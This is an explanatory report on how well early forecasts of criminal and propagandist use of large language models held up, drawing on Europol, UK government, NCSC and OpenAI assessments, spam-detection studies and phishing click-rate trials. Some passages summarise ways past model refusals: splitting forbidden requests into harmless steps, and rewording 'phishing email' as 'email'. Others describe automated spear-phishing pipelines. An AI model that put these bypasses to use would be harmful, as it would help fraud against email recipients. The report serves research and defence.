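# How accurate were early predictions of large language model misuse by criminals and propagandists?

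## What counts as an accurate prediction of misuse?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns patterns from large collections of text and can write, translate, converse and produce computer code. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on an LLM. Over the next year and a half, police agencies, governments, think tanks and AI companies predicted how criminals and propagandists would use the technology. Enough time has passed to compare those predictions with events, but the comparison takes some care because forecasters often didn't specify what would happen or by when, and there are no reliable counts of AI-assisted crime.

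LLMs existed before 2022, but that year ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser type a request in ordinary language and get a usable answer. It reached 100 million users in two months, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel's scientists also explain that a model produces fluent text more easily than factual text, because it learns to turn one sentence into many related ones without losing fluency. This is a serious defect for a doctor or a lawyer, but much less of a problem for a swindler, because a fraudulent message only has to sound right.

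Police had reason to think first of phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to steal data or money. Offenders send these messages in bulk or tailor them to one person, which is called spear phishing. In business email compromise, a related and costly fraud, the offender poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Bad grammar had long given many such messages away, but a chatbot can write grammatically in dozens of languages. It can also reword every message, which makes reused text harder to detect. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) explains that many defences work by recognising such text. There was a similar fear about code, that people who could not program would ask a chatbot for malicious software or buy a "dark LLM", a chatbot that sellers advertise to criminals as free of safety limits. Disinformation researchers worried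 about influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to shift opinion, often through fake accounts or fake news sites. Until then, these operations had needed people to write the posts.

### Four claims inside one warning

A sentence such as "AI will supercharge phishing" can mean at least four different things, and one scam email is enough to show the differences. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reproduces a phishing email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-written profile of its target. The supposed sender praises a researcher's recent paper, proposes a collaboration, and asks the researcher to open a link and apply before a deadline.

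The email shows that a model can do the task. Researchers call this a capability demonstration, and it is the easiest of the four claims to prove because one success is enough.

Whether offenders send such emails is a matter of adoption, meaning that they use AI at all, with or without any benefit. Evidence of adoption has to come from real inboxes. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the telecoms company Verizon cited a partner's finding in its 2025 report on data breaches that AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled over two years. This is evidence about senders' habits, but it doesn't measure how many recipients clicked, and without the starting share we can't tell whether AI-written emails are common.

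The third claim is that offenders succeed more because of AI. This is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an offender achieves with AI than with the tools and helpers already available. For the scam email, the right comparison is with a template, a translation program or a hired writer. Suppose a gang sends 100,000 template emails a week and robs ten people. It switches to an LLM, sends another 100,000, and again robs ten people. The gang has fully adopted the LLM and may have saved some hours of writing, but its takings have not risen. This will happen wherever writing was not the bottleneck, the step that limits how much crime an offender can commit. According to Hughes and colleagues, an important barrier to growth for many cybercrime businesses is the dull logistical work of administration, managing customers and cashing out.

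The last claim is that society suffers more harm. Uplift for one gang does not guarantee this, because the gang may be taking victims from its rivals, recipients may grow warier, or filters may improve. Some forum users whom Hughes and colleagues studied speculated that a large expansion of fraud would use up the supply of new victims. Total losses can also rise without any individual offender doing better, if cheap tools draw more people into fraud. The United Nations panel finds that existing evidence on society-wide effects, such as damage to public trust, captures snapshots but misses how events accumulate over time.

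Careful writers also move between these claims, sometimes for good reason. Bengio and colleagues judge it very likely that AI contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, voices or videos of a person). They cite evidence of capability, since the work is clearly within the models' abilities, and of adoption, since several sources report offenders using them. This evidence supports the conclusion that AI contributed, but it doesn't show how much, and most of the 2023 warnings matter only if the contribution is large.

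### What makes a prediction scoreable

In 2026 an open letter with more than 100 signatories warned that organisations of many kinds, from hospitals to technology firms, "could soon be at risk" from hackers who use AI, according to the summary in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The warning cannot be proved wrong as a forecast, because "could" is compatible with every outcome, "soon" has no deadline, and being "at risk" is a condition rather than an event. It may still be sensible as a call to strengthen defences. "Criminals could use this to write scam emails" has the same weakness as a forecast, and became true the first time a researcher used a model to write one.

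Events could contradict a more specific version, such as "There is a 60 per cent chance that fraudsters will use an LLM to write more than half of the business email compromise messages that a named email-security company intercepts in December 2024." This version includes a named actor, an act, a measure, a date and a probability.

The actor matters because evidence that a foreign intelligence service uses chatbots does not confirm a forecast about teenage novices. Naming the act distinguishes writing an email from using it to steal money. The measure sets the threshold and specifies whose count will be used, which prevents a later argument over whether AI use has become "widespread". Without a date, the forecaster could wait indefinitely to be proved right. The probability shows how much a miss should count against the forecaster. Someone who gives 60 per cent expects to be wrong four times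 in ten, so a single miss proves little, and a numerical score requires a series of forecasts.

The measure also has to fit the claim. The example above concerns only adoption. Testing a forecast of uplift would require comparing, for example, the share of recipients who pay after an AI-written message with the share who pay after an ordinary one. Testing a forecast of social harm would require total losses and an estimate of what they would have been without AI.

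A prediction without a percentage or an exact date can still be specific enough to grade roughly. For example, "Within two years most scam emails will be AI-written" could be proven wrong. Five verdicts cover the possible results, and the table gives an invented example of each. All but the last example are based on a forecast that by the end of 2024 most scam emails would be AI-written and would fool more people than before.

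| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The event happened at roughly the predicted scale and time | By the end of 2024 most scam emails were AI-written, and more recipients fell for them |
| Partly borne out | One part of the prediction came true and another did not | Most scam emails were AI-written, but no more recipients fell for them |
| Early | The direction was right and the date was wrong | Both parts came true, but only in 2026 |
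| Not borne out | Records that should have shown the event do not show it | Repeated sampling of scam emails up to late 2026 found few that were AI-written |
| Untestable | The wording fits any outcome, or no available record could settle the matter | The forecaster wrote only that criminals "could" use AI |

Two of these verdicts are easy to abuse. A prediction counts as "early" only if the event had happened by December 2026, because otherwise defenders of any failed forecast could say that the event is still coming. "Not borne out" could wrongly fail a prediction when the event happened but went unrecorded, so a lack of records counts against a prediction only if the event would have left evidence that someone was in a position to see.

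### What each kind of record can show

Evidence on misuse is poor. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no comprehensive and reliable statistics on how often AI-generated content causes harm, or how severe that harm is. In July the United Nations panel described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on limited evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late to help. Anyone grading the 2023 forecasts therefore has to rely on partial records, which err in different directions.

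AI companies have the closest view of how offenders use their models, because they can examine what users type. They publish some of this evidence in takedown reports, which describe users they removed for misuse. Such a report can leave little doubt that offenders used a model, and can show which steps of a crime they used it for. But the company cannot see what an offender does outside the chat, and it seldom knows whether a victim paid. It also cannot see its competitors' users or offenders who run open-weight models, which anyone can download and which, as Bengio and colleagues point out, attackers can use entirely offline. The company chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders generally cannot inspect the data. Separate reports are also not always independent evidence. Verizon's evidence that attackers use generative AI came, in words that TechInformed quotes, "as reported by the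 AI platforms themselves".

Victims' complaints to police and consumer agencies record the sums lost, which are needed to support a claim about social harm, but victims can report AI only if they notice it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who had conversed with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77 per cent of the time. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases. Convincing imitations are therefore less likely to be recorded as AI. Conversely, a victim who has read about voice cloning may blame AI for a call that a human mimic made. Many victims, including institutions, never complain, out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that reports of fraud do not always specify which model the offender used or how well existing defences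 performed.

Researchers can also study what offenders say to each other. Hughes and colleagues searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI-related terms and had begun between November 2022 and December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later extended the study to July 2026. These forums contain complaints, prices and failed experiments that no company would publish. But they are open to anyone, so they reveal little about invitation-only groups, large professional gangs or states. Offenders also have good reason to keep profitable methods secret, and some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that earlier innovations in cybercrime soon led to guides and tools being sold on the forums, so a major change elsewhere should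 have left similar evidence there. This is a fair argument about methods that spread, but it is weaker for methods that a few gangs keep to themselves.

The same study shows how people who look for one striking kind of misuse can easily mistake it for the typical case. When the researchers used an LLM to select relevant threads, they got long, detailed discussions of AI-assisted coding. Random samples from the same archive showed that other uses of AI, which the LLM's selection had missed entirely, were far more common.

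Security companies collect data from many customers' machines and mailboxes, so they can notice changes in attacks that a single victim could not. But they also sell protection. Hughes and colleagues see a clear incentive for them to present small experiments by criminals as a major phenomenon, and note that such companies helped market the threat of dark LLMs. This is a reason to ask how a vendor identified AI in an attack and what share of all attacks its examples represent, but not a reason to discard the data. AI companies also have mixed incentives, since they benefit from looking vigilant but are harmed if they look dangerous.

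Laboratory experiments provide the control that all these records lack. Researchers can give one group a chatbot and another group ordinary tools, and measure the difference. They can also make the task realistic. AISI built multi-step tests around romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft, with simulated offenders, some of whom had no technical skills. But experiments can't show whether criminals actually use chatbots in these ways. Hughes and colleagues call laboratory demonstrations "a poor guide" to what criminals take up, because experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that are impractical or unprofitable for an ordinary offender, who may find an old ready-made script cheaper.

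Laboratory tests can also overestimate what a model can do, if its training data included the test, or underestimate it, if the testers fail to draw out its full ability. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders who added supporting software got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. Results also go out of date quickly. An experiment with a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence about the AI agents of 2026, which use software tools to carry out a chain of actions with little human input.

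Incident databases collect individual cases. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They can show that a kind of misuse has happened at least once, but they are weak measures of how often it happens because they depend heavily on press coverage. Journalists are more likely to report a cloned executive's voice than a well-worded fake invoice. Bengio and colleagues show a steep increase since 2021 in the OECD monitor's monthly count of incidents that involve AI-generated content. This may reflect both growing misuse and growing interest among journalists. The count also includes deepfake pornography, so it can't be used as a measure of language model misuse.

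Even a complete count of attacks would leave their cause uncertain. Recorded attacks may increase because criminals use AI or because defenders detect more of them, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that incident and threat reports "rarely allow for confident attribution". Evidence that runs against the interest of the people who supply it helps somewhat. Criminals who sell hacking tools would profit from proof that AI improves those tools, so their failure to offer any is better evidence against such an improvement than the same silence from someone with nothing to sell.

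## What did police, governments, think tanks and labs predict?

Forecasts of AI misuse began well before ChatGPT. In February 2018 researchers from universities, think tanks and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected that over about the next five years AI would make existing attacks cheaper and more common, and make some new kinds possible. A year later OpenAI built GPT-2, an early LLM, but at first released only a small version because, according to The Decoder, it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. It released the full model that November. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compared such fears with experience. The company had stopped hundreds of users trying to misuse GPT-3, the next model in the series. Some of the misuse, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing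 racist fantasies, was either unexpected or more common than expected. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limit made little difference to rule-breaking, and the company began to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk.

### Cheaper propaganda, and doubts about its effect

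Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published the most detailed forecast about propaganda, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, in January 2023, but much of the thinking behind it predates ChatGPT. In October 2021, researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory held a two-day workshop with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy. The paper builds on that discussion and later research, but does not present its conclusions as the workshop's consensus.

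The 2023 report "Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" sorted the changes it predicted by actors, behaviour and content. Lower writing costs would attract more propagandists, and more kinds of them, and would favour firms that sell propaganda as a service. Campaigns would grow, and it would become cheaper to test a message on one platform before spreading it to others. New tactics might appear, such as chatbots that argue with one target at a time. Messages from propagandists who knew little of their target's language or culture would become more persuasive. Messages would also be harder to discover, because investigators often catch a campaign by finding the same text copied across many accounts.

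A short calculation supports the claim about cost. Suppose a worker earns *w* an hour and can either write *H* posts in that time or review *R* posts that a model has written. A fraction *p* of the model's posts are good enough to use. Writing *n* posts by hand costs *nw/H*. To obtain *n* usable posts from the model, the worker must review *n/p* of them, which costs *nw/(pR)* if the cost of running the model is negligible. The model is therefore cheaper whenever

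*R/H* > 1/*p*

If a fifth of the model's posts are usable, using the model saves money when a worker can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. For example, a worker who earns $10 an hour and writes ten posts an hour takes 100 hours to write 1,000 posts, which costs $1,000. If the same worker can review 100 posts an hour, finding 1,000 usable ones among 5,000 takes 50 hours and costs $500.

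This saving applies only to writing, which may not be what limits a propagandist. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a propagandist also needs a way to distribute the text and an audience that can be influenced by it.

The paper states "high confidence" only that language models would be useful for influence operations, and it describes their exact use as unclear. An accompanying blog post went further, predicting that the models "will likely transform online influence operations" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say*, 2023). However, the paper describes many of its scenarios as possibilities and states that its technical projections are "not intended as explicit forecasts", so it would be unfair to grade every item in its list as a firm prediction.

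They also said they did not know whether general research would produce unplanned persuasive abilities, whether specially trained models would serve propagandists better than ordinary ones, how much anyone would invest, or whether governments or industries would agree not to use models for propaganda. Nor did they know when easy tools for generating text would reach the public. AI-generated profile photographs had become common in influence operations once a website offered them to anyone, so they expected similar tools for text to lead propagandists to adopt AI sooner and more widely. ChatGPT, released two months before the paper, largely met that condition.

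In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the original ChatGPT. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document that draws on tests by more than 50 outside experts, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 "can rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor, although its tendency to invent facts would make it less useful where accuracy mattered. OpenAI expected it to be better than GPT-3 at writing realistic, targeted content, and warned that large amounts of false text could lead people to doubt true information as well.

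In October 2023, three researchers who study communication and reasoning published the best-known sceptical reply. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were "overblown". It addressed the common worries that there would be more misinformation, that it would be better made, and that propagandists would tailor it to each reader.

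On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and that the existing supply already meets this demand. On quality, the Oxford Internet Institute, where Simon worked, explains in a summary that more polish may conflict with a propagandist's other aims, such as looking authentic. On tailoring, a model can write a different message for every voter, but it does little to improve the systems that decide who receives which message. Earlier research had also found that such targeting had limited persuasive effects on most recipients because they did not pay attention to the messages. Simon and Altay later made a similar case in *Generative AI and elections* against the warnings about the 2024 elections.

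The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Goldstein and colleagues were most confident that language models would be useful to propagandists, whereas Simon, Altay and Mercier were writing about effects on the public. A propagandist who halved the wage bill but persuaded nobody new would fit both accounts. They disagree mainly about personalised persuasion, which Goldstein and colleagues thought might become powerful, though they admitted the benefit was uncertain, and which Simon, Altay and Mercier considered unproven. The forecast by Simon, Altay and Mercier is hard to grade because "overblown" has no date or threshold. A testable version would be that wide use of generative AI by propagandists does not greatly increase the misinformation that people read and believe.

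### Easier fraud and hacking

Early forecasts about crime were less cautious. In January 2023 the polling company OnePoll surveyed 1,500 IT decision-makers in North America, Britain and Australia for BlackBerry, a Canadian company that sold security software. BlackBerry's *ChatGPT May Already Be Used in Nation State Cyberattacks* (2023) reports that 51 per cent expected a successful cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT" within a year. A blog post on the same survey, *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* (2023), adds that 78 per cent expected one within two years. The most common fear was more believable phishing emails, at 53 per cent. Help for inexperienced hackers and the spread of misinformation each worried 49 per cent, and new malware worried 48 per cent.

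The 51 per cent is the share of respondents who expected an attack, not the probability they gave it. Those respondents could have been certain of an attack or thought it only slightly more likely than not. A single attack would be enough to fulfil the prediction, and the question did not specify who had to credit ChatGPT or on what evidence. BlackBerry also had a commercial interest in the subject, and reported in the same press release that 82 per cent planned to invest in AI-driven security within two years.

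The security experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI assessed whether it improved on the tools attackers already had, and found that it mostly did not. It could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but it was poor at building programs to exploit them. It was no better than existing tools for researching a target or moving around a network, and worse at finding new vulnerabilities. In tests of deception, GPT-4 struggled to list suitable targets or use recent information, but it wrote realistic emails to a company's employees once a tester supplied the background. OpenAI concluded that the model continued a trend of potentially lowering the cost of some steps in a successful attack. This conclusion covered one model in early 2023 and did not predict how later models would perform. The company also acknowledged that its choice of testers, many with ties to English-speaking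 Western countries, probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

On 27 March, two weeks after GPT-4's release, the European Union's police agency published its own warning. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) was based on workshops in which the agency's specialists, from fields including organised crime, cybercrime and counterterrorism, tried to get the chatbot to help with crimes. They started with GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version. When they repeated their requests with GPT-4, all of them still worked, and some answers were more advanced. The public report is a shortened version of one written only for police forces.

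Europol's main concerns were fraud, disinformation and cybercrime. It wrote that criminals could use LLMs to produce phishing and online fraud faster, "much more authentically, and at significantly increased scale". Fraudsters with only basic English could now convincingly impersonate an organisation or person, and adapt a message to anything from a fake investment to business email compromise. Europol also warned that propagandists could spread a chosen story with little effort, and that people who could not program could obtain basic tools such as fake login pages. They could get past ChatGPT's safeguards by dividing a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps. Europol acknowledged that all the information ChatGPT gave was already freely available online, but argued that specific steps and follow-up questions made it much easier to use. The workshops could not establish this uplift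 because they included no comparison with a search engine.

Europol also wrote that malicious users had quickly exploited ChatGPT to create malware. But the report's next example is a demonstration by researchers at the security company Check Point, who had used ChatGPT to assemble an attack, from the phishing email to remote control of the victim's computer. The demonstration is strong evidence that ChatGPT could be used this way, but only weak evidence that criminals were doing so.

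The agency's most quoted prediction is that dark LLMs "may become a key criminal business model of the future". The agency gave no date or probability and did not say how many sales would make a business model "key".

### Dates and odds from the British government

In October 2023, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published forecasts that are easier to check. *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* draws on research, intelligence assessments and expert opinion. Its central judgement was that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats.

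The government expected tailored phishing and copied malware to make cyber intrusions faster, larger and more effective. It thought generative AI would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers do things they previously couldn't. But it considered full automation of hacking unlikely by 2025, and thought criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware. It didn't say what the comparison was with, though the context suggests uses such as fraud.

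The government considered it highly likely that criminals would adopt generative AI at the same pace as the general population, with a few innovative groups ahead of the rest. Pollsters regularly ask the public about AI, which gives this prediction a clear benchmark, but nobody can draw a representative sample of fraudsters to compare with it. The government also thought it highly likely that criminals' use of AI would make scams, fraud, impersonation and voice cloning more frequent and more sophisticated. It did not estimate the financial damage, although the consultancy Deloitte later did so for fraud in the United States.

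The UK government's predictions about public trust were vaguer. It expected risks to political systems to grow until they were as significant as digital risks. It also said that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content", which risked eroding trust in government and increasing polarisation. This was a weaker claim than the popular one that 90 per cent of online content would be synthetic by then. The government also predicted that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge, which is sensible advice to planners but almost impossible to get wrong.

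On 24 January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence services that advises on computer security, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The report draws on classified intelligence, industry information, academic work and open sources. It grades the likelihood of its predictions more carefully than any other forecast of the period, using terms from a "probability yardstick" that British intelligence analysts share. Each term stands for a range of probabilities.

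| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Here, "a realistic possibility" means nearly even odds, which is more likely than it may sound. "Almost certain" means that at most one such prediction in 20 should turn out wrong.

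The NCSC used that term for its main prediction, that AI would increase the number and impact of cyber attacks over the two years to January 2026. It expected AI to do this by improving existing methods. AI would likely add to the global threat of ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, because better phishing would give them more ways into networks. More advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and highly likely to remain limited to attackers with good data, expertise and money. The NCSC was almost certain that, towards 2025 and beyond, capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. It was much more confident about this than Europol was in its similar prediction about dark LLMs, and its prediction covered more kinds of product.

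The NCSC made one prediction without a probability word such as "likely". It wrote that, in the period to 2025, generative AI would make it difficult for everyone, however well they understood security, to judge whether an email or password reset request was genuine.

The assessment also breaks down the expected uplift by attacker and activity. Reconnaissance is researching a target, lateral movement is moving from one computer to others in the same network, and exfiltration is removing stolen data.

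| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Phishing, other social engineering, passwords | Malware and exploits (tools) | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
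| Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | No uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's scale runs from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone is stronger than "moderate uplift". The NCSC did not attach numbers to these steps. "From low base" means that novices would improve a great deal on their earlier performance but could still be well behind professionals.

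The column on tools is hard to reconcile with the rest of the assessment. It gives novices a moderate uplift in malware and exploits, more than organised criminals would get. But the NCSC also wrote that any limited uplift in developing malware and exploits was highly likely to be restricted to attackers who were already capable. It expected capable groups to sell their tools, so it may have meant that novices would benefit by buying them. If so, novices buying better malware would support the forecast, but novices using a chatbot to write advanced malware themselves would contradict it.

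The NCSC based its whole forecast on the explicit assumption that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in the period. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. It warned that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and for attacks on software flaws that the makers do not yet know about. If the assumption failed, the forecast's limits on advanced attacks would no longer apply. But the NCSC did not explain how anyone would recognise a breakthrough, so the forecast's defenders could call any surprising advance a breakthrough and its critics could dispute that.

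The NCSC also said that an increase in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a poor test of its prediction, because all three could increase for other reasons.

### The forecasts side by side

Nearly all the forecasters who considered crime expected better phishing. They did not work independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. OpenAI staff helped write both the January 2023 paper on propaganda and the GPT-4 document, and the NCSC is part of the British government, which had published its own forecast three months earlier. The forecasters had also seen much the same demonstrations of fluent text. They differed more over malware and hacking. Europol emphasised what beginners could now attempt, while the British government and OpenAI emphasised what the models still could not do.

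The table gathers the main predictions. Where a forecaster used a probability word or a hedge, the last column keeps it.

| Forecaster and date | Method | Prediction | Deadline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues, January 2023 | Expert workshop and research review | Language models will be useful for influence operations | None | High confidence |
| Goldstein and colleagues, January 2023 | Same | More propagandists, larger campaigns, more persuasive text that is harder to discover | "Medium term" | Mostly "may", "could" or "likely" |
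| BlackBerry, February 2023 | Survey of 1,500 IT decision makers | A successful cyberattack credited to ChatGPT | One year; two years | 51% of respondents; 78% of respondents |
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Tests by outside experts | GPT-4 lowers the cost of some steps in an attack, but is no better than existing tools for exploiting vulnerabilities | None; concerns GPT-4 only | "Potentially" for lower costs |
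| Europol, March 2023 | Staff workshops with ChatGPT | Faster, more convincing phishing and fraud on a larger scale | None | "Can" |
| Europol, March 2023 | Same | Dark LLMs become a key criminal business model | "The future" | "May" |
| UK government, October 2023 | Research, intelligence and expert opinion | AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | 2025 | "More likely" |
| UK government, October 2023 | Same | Criminals adopt AI at the public's pace | 2025, from the paper's scope | Highly likely |
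| UK government, October 2023 | Same | AI fully automates computer hacking | 2025 | Unlikely |
| UK government, October 2023 | Same | Synthetic media form a large proportion of online content | 2026 | "Could" |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier, October 2023 | Review of existing research | AI affects misinformation much less than people fear | None | No probability |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Classified and open intelligence | More cyber attacks, with greater impact | January 2026 | Almost certain |
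| NCSC, January 2024 | Same | AI contributes to the ransomware threat | January 2026 | Likely |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Same | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI | Before 2025 | Unlikely |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Same | Capable groups sell AI-enabled tools | "2025 and beyond" | Almost certain |

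## Did phishing emails become AI-written and more effective?

Nearly all the early forecasters expected better phishing. Testing that expectation requires measuring the share of phishing messages that AI writes, the share of recipients who fall for a message, and the number of messages that criminals send. The number of victims is the number of messages multiplied by the share of recipients who fall for them, so more AI-written email creates more victims only if it raises one of those two numbers.

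### How much malicious email did AI write?

The best estimate comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with Barracuda, which sells email filtering. They analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that AI was writing at least 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise messages by April 2025.

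Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* reports that the AI share of spam climbed steadily from ChatGPT's release until early 2024, jumped in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July 2024. The AI share of business email compromise was already just over a tenth in July 2023 and rose only a few points in the next 21 months.

Investigators can read an email but can't see how its sender produced it. The researchers therefore assumed that people wrote practically all emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a detector labels one of those emails as AI-written, it is almost certainly wrong, so the researchers could use them to estimate how often the detector raises a false alarm. They also tested the detector on emails they had generated with AI to measure how often it misses AI text.

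Together the two error rates allow a correction. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human-written emails and correctly flags a fraction *t* of AI-written ones. If it flags a fraction *a* of all emails, the true AI share *s* is

*s* = (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In an invented example, a detector flagged 2 per cent of old emails, catches 80 per cent of known AI emails and now flags 41 per cent of incoming spam. These figures would imply that AI wrote (41 − 2)/(80 − 2), or half, of the spam. The researchers ran three detectors and based their published shares on the most precise one, which is why they call the estimates conservative.

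Some errors are harder to correct. Criminals may use different models and instructions from the ones the researchers tried, and people's own writing may have changed since 2022. A detector also can't distinguish an email that a chatbot wrote from one that it only edited. Sublime Security, another email-security company, points to theoretical work showing that detection must get less reliable as AI text becomes more like human text. The sample is also limited to emails that Barracuda caught, mostly sent to countries where English is widely spoken.

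Chatbots are well suited to bulk spam because the sender needs many versions of a simple message. Business email compromise depends on knowing who approves payments, which supplier is waiting for one and how the boss writes. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, said in a press release that CybersecAsia quoted that such attacks need more careful tuning to the victim's context, and that people still wrote the vast majority of them. Fraudulent payment requests can be very short, which gives a detector less text to analyse, so the 14 per cent figure for these attacks may be more of an underestimate than the 51 per cent figure for spam.

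The AI-written emails in the study were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but put no more pressure on the reader to act urgently. Some were reworded copies of one another, apparently because senders were testing which version got past filters or attracted more clicks. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". Cidon was not concerned about AI-written spam as long as it remained text, and worried more about cheap voice cloning, according to Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*.

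The 51 per cent figure is a share of spam, which is unsolicited bulk email and includes much advertising, so it does not measure how much phishing AI writes. AutoSPF, a vendor of email-authentication tools, quotes a higher figure from a 2025 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in which "AI-supported" phishing campaigns "reportedly" made up more than 80 per cent of observed social engineering worldwide. A campaign could qualify as AI-supported if its organisers used AI for any step, such as building a fake login page, so even an accurate figure would be weak evidence of how often AI writes the emails.

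### Did AI-written messages fool more people?

*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) explains that criminals used to have to choose between bulk phishing, which is cheap but seldom works, and spear phishing, which works well but takes time. They would no longer have to choose if a model could tailor messages for a few cents each. Researchers have tested this by sending people harmless imitation phishing emails and counting how many clicked the link.

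*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an early trial with 112 participants, compared phishing emails written by GPT-4 with ones people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive email credible and relevant. For a late 2024 trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for each target, wrote a profile, composed an email with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sent it. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Models usually refused to write a "phishing email", but the researchers got around most refusals by asking for an "email" instead.

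*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial of tailored emails. It covered 7,741 employees of a German university as part of their regular security training. The researchers ran small open-weight models on their own hardware, as a criminal who wanted to leave no trace might do.

| Trial | Participants | Clicked on ordinary phishing | Clicked on AI-written email | Clicked on expert's email |
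|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The 54 and 12 per cent in the middle row have become the best-known numbers on the subject. Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report gives exactly the same two figures, so they very likely come from this trial of 101 people and not from attacks on Microsoft's customers. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same experiment, so it is not a second confirmation.

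Comparing 54 with 12 per cent exaggerates what AI contributed, because the emails also differed in how well they fitted the reader. The ordinary email was adapted spam that mentioned a research seminar, while the AI emails referred to each person's own work. The human expert's email, which offered students a place on a research project, matched the AI's 54 per cent. Even this comparison is loose, because the expert sent one email to the whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 72 per cent.

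The models improved between the two small trials. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71 per cent of their AI emails needed no changes, up from 25 per cent of those from 2023. But the click rates for the experts' emails and for ordinary phishing were both much lower in the later trial, so the emails or the participants must have differed in other ways. The table therefore does not establish that AI caught up with human experts.

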